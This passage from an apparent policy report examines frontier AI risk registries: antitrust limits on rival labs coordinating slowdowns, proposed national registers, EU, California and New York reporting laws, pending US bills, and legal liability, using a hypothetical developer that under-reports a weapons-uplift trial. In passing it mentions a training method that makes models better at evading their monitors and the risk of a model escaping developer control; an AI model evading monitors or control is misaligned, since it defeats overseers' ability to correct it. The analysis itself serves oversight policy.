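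An agreement to slow down would raise more serious antitrust concerns, because it restricts what companies sell. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a deal could count as an agreement between competitors to limit output or slow innovation. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI development that made paid subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September and the public support it received the same day from Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*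 (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

These are only allegations, and several executives endorsing an essay is not clearly an agreement. But a registry showing who had paused which model, and when, would give future plaintiffs much more evidence, so lawyers may well advise developers to file late or write vaguely, even if the developers have nothing to hide about safety.

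### What American officials have said

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

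Officials have been much friendlier to narrower cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law has room for safety work and offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes one of his predecessors, Jonathan Kanter, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also thought existing law was enough. This agreement between current and former officials gives developers some reassurance, but their speeches don't bind courts or later administrations.

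Written antitrust guidance on collaboration between competitors is scarce. The Biden administration withdrew the two federal antitrust agencies' general guidelines in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July, though the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether rivals who coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection.

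The closest official text is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, to which Woodward alluded. In it, both agencies explained that companies could usually share technical details of threats and defences without raising antitrust concerns, unlike prices, output or business plans. Reports of jailbreaks fit this description well, but risk tiers for unreleased models don't, because according to Mondaq's article the statement doesn't necessarily cover capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

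Holland & Knight also points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives partial protection. If companies notify the government of a qualifying joint venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses from them instead of three times that amount. Congress extended this protection to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies taking part in them.

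### Delay, averages and a neutral keeper

From 1996 until 2023, US antitrust agencies normally did not challenge surveys of hospital prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five hospitals, with no hospital contributing more than 25%. The figures also had to keep readers from identifying any one hospital's data. The agencies have since withdrawn this rule, but it shows which precautions they used to find reassuring.

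Those precautions suit wages better than risk tiers. A hospital can still use a wage figure that is three months old, but a developer that learns three months late that a training method is dangerous may already have used it.

Averages cause a different problem because there are so few developers. Suppose five of them file ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, and the registry publishes only the average, 3.8. The ratings must add up to 19, so four are 4s and one is a 3. Alder, the developer that filed the 3, now knows that all four rivals are at level 4, but a hospital reading the same average can't tell which model to avoid.

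A neutral keeper could do better by giving different readers different information. Developers would send the keeper their forecasts, tiers and dates in confidence. If Alder discovered that a common training method made models better at evading their monitors, the keeper would immediately pass on a technical warning without Alder's name, the model's tier or the planned release date. It would publish the full entry when the model went on sale, by which time competitors could learn most of it from the system card.

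Rivals might still guess where the warning came from, and models that a developer never releases would need another trigger for publication. The registry's keeper would also hold the whole industry's plans, so its staff couldn't be on loan from Birch. If the Standards Authority's members both fund it and fill its working groups, it would need to keep its registry staff separate from them.

Developers can submit a specific plan for a common scale or standards body to the Justice Department through its business review procedure and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit, but it would give developers some assurance about the department's own intentions.

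## Government registers and reporting laws

A government can order developers to file, whereas a voluntary standards body depends on their willingness. A government can also read the entries without showing them to rival developers, which avoids much of the trouble with competition law.

### Two designs for a national register

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed a confidential register for models slightly more capable than GPT-4. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the proposal. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office, perhaps in the Commerce or Energy Department. They would not have to hand over the model or the data files, and officials would have to protect trade secrets.

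Nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model, so a developer would have to register a model before selling it. A deceptive filing would lead to substantial penalties, with a minimum of de-registration, which would in effect take the model off the market. But a government might hesitate to de-register a model once hospitals and banks relied on it, and developers would know that.

McKernon and colleagues proposed a more detailed list of contents, which includes the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, the origin of the data, the security around the model, the monitoring after release, and the developer's own test results and how it got them. The list doesn't include a risk tier. Officials would have to rate the model themselves from this evidence, which removes the most obvious place for a developer to enter a false rating.

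But to keep the burden low, the register would mostly collect information that developers already have, so a developer that avoided a revealing test would have nothing to report from it. McKernon and colleagues describe a stricter model, the US register of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where inspectors confirm what the laboratories disclose and key staff undergo background checks.

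Their main means of enforcement is also better at catching missing entries than false ones. Customers would be allowed to use only registered models, with fines based on turnover as a secondary penalty. A hospital can easily check that Alder's model is on the register, but it can't check that Alder described the tests accurately. Developers would also be allowed to limit their updates to the most capable model in each family on each measured dimension. If Alder understated a new model's hacking ability, it might be able to argue that the entry for an older model in the same family already covered the new one.

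Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their Carnegie plan with the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. The final AI Act dropped that idea. The European Commission publishes a list of models it thinks pose systemic risk, but the details go to its AI Office in confidence, which is fairly close to the Carnegie plan.

### What developers must report now

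Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, before each release, a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

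California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. They must also send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly fills a gap in the two register proposals, since those cover models only from deployment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

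| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the filings | AI Office, in confidence; sometimes a public summary | The public, except for incident reports and internal-use summaries | The public, except for incident reports |
| Scale | Developer's own | Developer's own | Developer's own |
| Outside check | Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can test models itself | No audit, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | No audit |
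| Maximum penalty for a false statement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | EU-wide whistleblower directive | Protection for staff who work on catastrophic risks | None in the act itself |

Illinois has also enacted AI safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

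The penalties are far higher in Europe than in California. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million in Europe for misleading the Commission. California's maximum is far below the $40 million that an honest high rating cost Alder in the earlier example, so misreporting would cost Alder less even if it were certain to be caught. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general would hurt Alder in other ways, though.

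None of these laws produces ratings that readers can compare across developers, because each lets developers define their own thresholds. The laws have, however, made the subjects of the ratings somewhat more uniform. California and New York both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU code requires signatories to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for exactly these four, although the company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The law may therefore have led OpenAI to rate manipulation when it otherwise would not have, but OpenAI still chose the thresholds for its tiers.

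A developer can largely use one document for both Europe and California. METR (2025) published an example framework, drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from SB 53, that includes a section for risk tiers. METR warned that the example might not fully comply with either. If all developers started from such a template, their entries would be easier to compare, but readers would still have to work out whether one company's third tier matched another's.

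### Hazard levels set by federal agencies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document that appeared in November, would take control of the rating scale away from developers. It isn't the text of a bill and has no legal force. It is hard to judge how much support it has because it names no author or sponsor.

Under the plan, NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

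This approach is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. An AI model's ability to help a novice build a weapon can't be measured so directly. The agencies could agree on a definition in six months, but they would then face the same problem as developers in deciding whether a particular test result meets it.

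The second part of the plan would deal with this problem by placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, as is done with bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards suited each model's risk. An examiner who was present for a bad test would know about it immediately.

The document doesn't specify whether the developer or the examiner would assign a model's level, or who would see that level. It proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or misrepresent their systems' safety, but only in a section about defence AI, so it states no penalty for a developer that lies about a commercial chatbot.

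Outside groups have pressed for a similar shift from companies to government. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws (ARI, 2026). One of the signatories, FAR.AI, could gain business from compulsory audits, but the case for them has other support. Brundage (2026), a paper on auditing with authors from more than two dozen institutions, also concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

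### Secret reviews and pending bills

The US government already examines some models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June ruled out any licensing requirement and set up voluntary reviews in which developers can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House finished its method for these reviews by early August and has kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to publish the results or reveal that a review took place.

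If officials apply one method to every developer's models, they may hold the most comparable outside ratings in the country. But nobody else can use those ratings, and a developer can't tell whether the government judged its rivals by the same standard. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise based on export control. For decades, the government published the encryption strength at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret, which would also make it harder for developers to train models for those tests.

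A Semafor columnist argues in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that critics overestimate what the government is hiding, because the science of testing is still immature and the reviews mainly give officials advance notice of new AI abilities. That may be right, but the immaturity of the testing methods is a reason not to keep them secret, since outside experts could help improve them.

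Several proposals would make outside checks compulsory. In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that relies on private evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a developer that chose its own evaluator could still replace a strict one the following year.

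An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The term covers a foreseeable danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits after the June suspension. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft.

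The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would use government testers instead. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, unless it missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace such reviews.

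Other plans are less advanced or less specific. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of large models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would require independent audits, according to De Mooy, and would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write risk-based standards and independent auditors to confirm that models meet them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

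Congress hadn't passed any of these by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If Congress overrides state reporting laws before a federal system is running, developers could spend a year or more with fewer duties than they have now.

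### One under-rated model under each system

Alder's two biology trials show where each system could catch a false entry. Alder's level 3 starts when a model doubles the number of novices who succeed. In the first trial, the model raised that number from 5 of 40 to 12. In the second, which had a shorter time limit, the model raised it only from 5 to 8. Alder mentioned only the second trial when it filed a level 2 rating.

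The two trials together had 10 successes without the model and exactly double that, 20, with it. The time limit changed between the trials, so it is doubtful that their results should be combined, but a reader who saw both would at least ask why Alder was so sure of level 2.

Small trials also make this kind of selection easy. Suppose the model does double the success rate, from 12.5% to 25%. A trial of 40 people would still have fewer than 10 successes by chance about 44% of the time. If Alder can run the trial twice and report only the lower result, it has about a 69% chance of getting a result below the threshold without changing the time limit.

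Under the Carnegie plan, an official would read about the second trial and have no particular reason to doubt it. Alder's disclosure would be deceptive, but the government would find out only if someone told it about the first trial. McKernon and colleagues' register asks for the results of any evaluations the developer conducted, so leaving one out would plainly break the rules. Alder would also have to confirm its entry twice a year, so someone at the company would have to repeat the omission, and an employee who went along with it once might refuse to do it again.

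The EU has more ways to catch Alder. The code requires a safety margin, and 8 successes is close enough to 10 that the AI Office could ask whether Alder had applied one. An independent evaluator might repeat the trial, unless Alder showed that the model was no riskier than one already judged safe, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can also demand documents, including the records of the first trial, and fine Alder for supplying incomplete information. But officials have to suspect something first, and they may not prioritize a report on a low-tier model.

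In California, Alder would publish a summary that mentioned only the second trial. The attorney general could argue that the summary was a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so Alder would reply that the shorter limit was more realistic. The state would need evidence of Alder's motive, such as a message from a manager asking for a lower number.

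That evidence would probably come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority to address it. The law doesn't include outside evaluators among those recipients. This gap matters because evaluators are often best able to understand the problem, and one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. In New York, Alder's employee would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

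The pending federal proposals could catch the omission at different stages. Under Anthropic's proposal, registered evaluators might notice the first trial when they examined Alder's records, but the 72-hour duty applies only to imminent danger, and a model that belongs one tier higher wouldn't necessarily qualify. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could ask for both trials. It could rerun automated hacking tests within 30 days, but a new laboratory trial with 80 novices might well take more than 60 days, and Alder could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

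The November framework would give the government the best chance. An examiner inside the company could see the first result before anyone had decided to repeat the trial, and Alder couldn't defend itself with its own definition of level 3. The examiner would still need to know that the trial existed. Any of these systems would work better if developers had to register each trial's time limit and number of participants before starting it, so that a missing result would be visible.

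### When an honest entry becomes evidence

Laws that require developers to record their models' dangers also create documents that injured people can use against the developers. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A company that warned of an accident in a filing can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. In 1978 a California jury that had learned of Ford's own crash tests ordered the company to pay $125 million in punitive damages over a Pinto that caught fire. The judge later cut this to $3.5 million.

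A numerical rating could be even more useful to a plaintiff. Under a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Say Alder's entry gives a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, and Alder declined to spend $4 million on a filter that would have halved the chance. The filter would have saved 0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million a year on average, so Alder looks negligent. If Alder had filed 0.05% instead, the saving would appear to be $2.5 million, and skipping the filter would look reasonable. Courts seldom apply the test so literally, but lawyers will consider it when they advise a developer on its entry.

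The pressure would grow if Congress created new grounds for suing. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care. Confidential filing gives limited protection. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which stops journalists from requesting them but doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

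Candour can also help a defendant. A developer that found a danger, recorded it and added the right safeguards has good evidence of reasonable care. Pleading ignorance is risky, since courts generally expect manufacturers to know what experts know about their products. Candour carries the most legal risk for a developer that records a serious danger and then releases the model without doing enough about it, and most people would want that company to lose in court. But a developer can't be certain that a jury will consider its safeguards adequate, so even a careful one has some reason to soften its wording.

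A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. Some safe harbours keep reports out of court. US law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, and a 2005 law makes hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations privileged. Other safe harbours reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, which hasn't become law, would shield AI developers from certain suits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published specified documents about their models.

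The main objection is that people harmed by a model could lose their best evidence or their right to compensation, and developers would then have less reason to prevent the harm. A developer might also file every alarming result just to keep it from juries. The 2005 hospital law limits this by leaving original medical records unprotected, so a hospital can't hide a patient's chart by attaching it to a report.

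A badly drafted safe harbour can even reward silence. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), when it gave military contractors a defence against some claims of defective design, but only if they had warned the government about dangers that they knew of and the government didn't. The justices reasoned that without this condition, a contractor would gain by keeping quiet. The condition covers only known dangers, though, so a contractor that never looks for a problem has nothing to report. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* seems to describe the same weakness when it complains that the protections for military equipment can shield AI companies even from risks they should have anticipated.

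An AI registry could borrow from both laws. Courts could admit the underlying tests but exclude the tier a developer filed and its explanation, unless the developer knew the entry was false. Alder could then enter level 3 without giving a plaintiff anything beyond the records of its two trials, while knowingly entering a false level 2 would make the entry admissible too. Alder might still prefer never to have run the first trial, since a jury could see that 12 of 40 novices succeeded, so the registry law would also have to specify which tests Alder must run.
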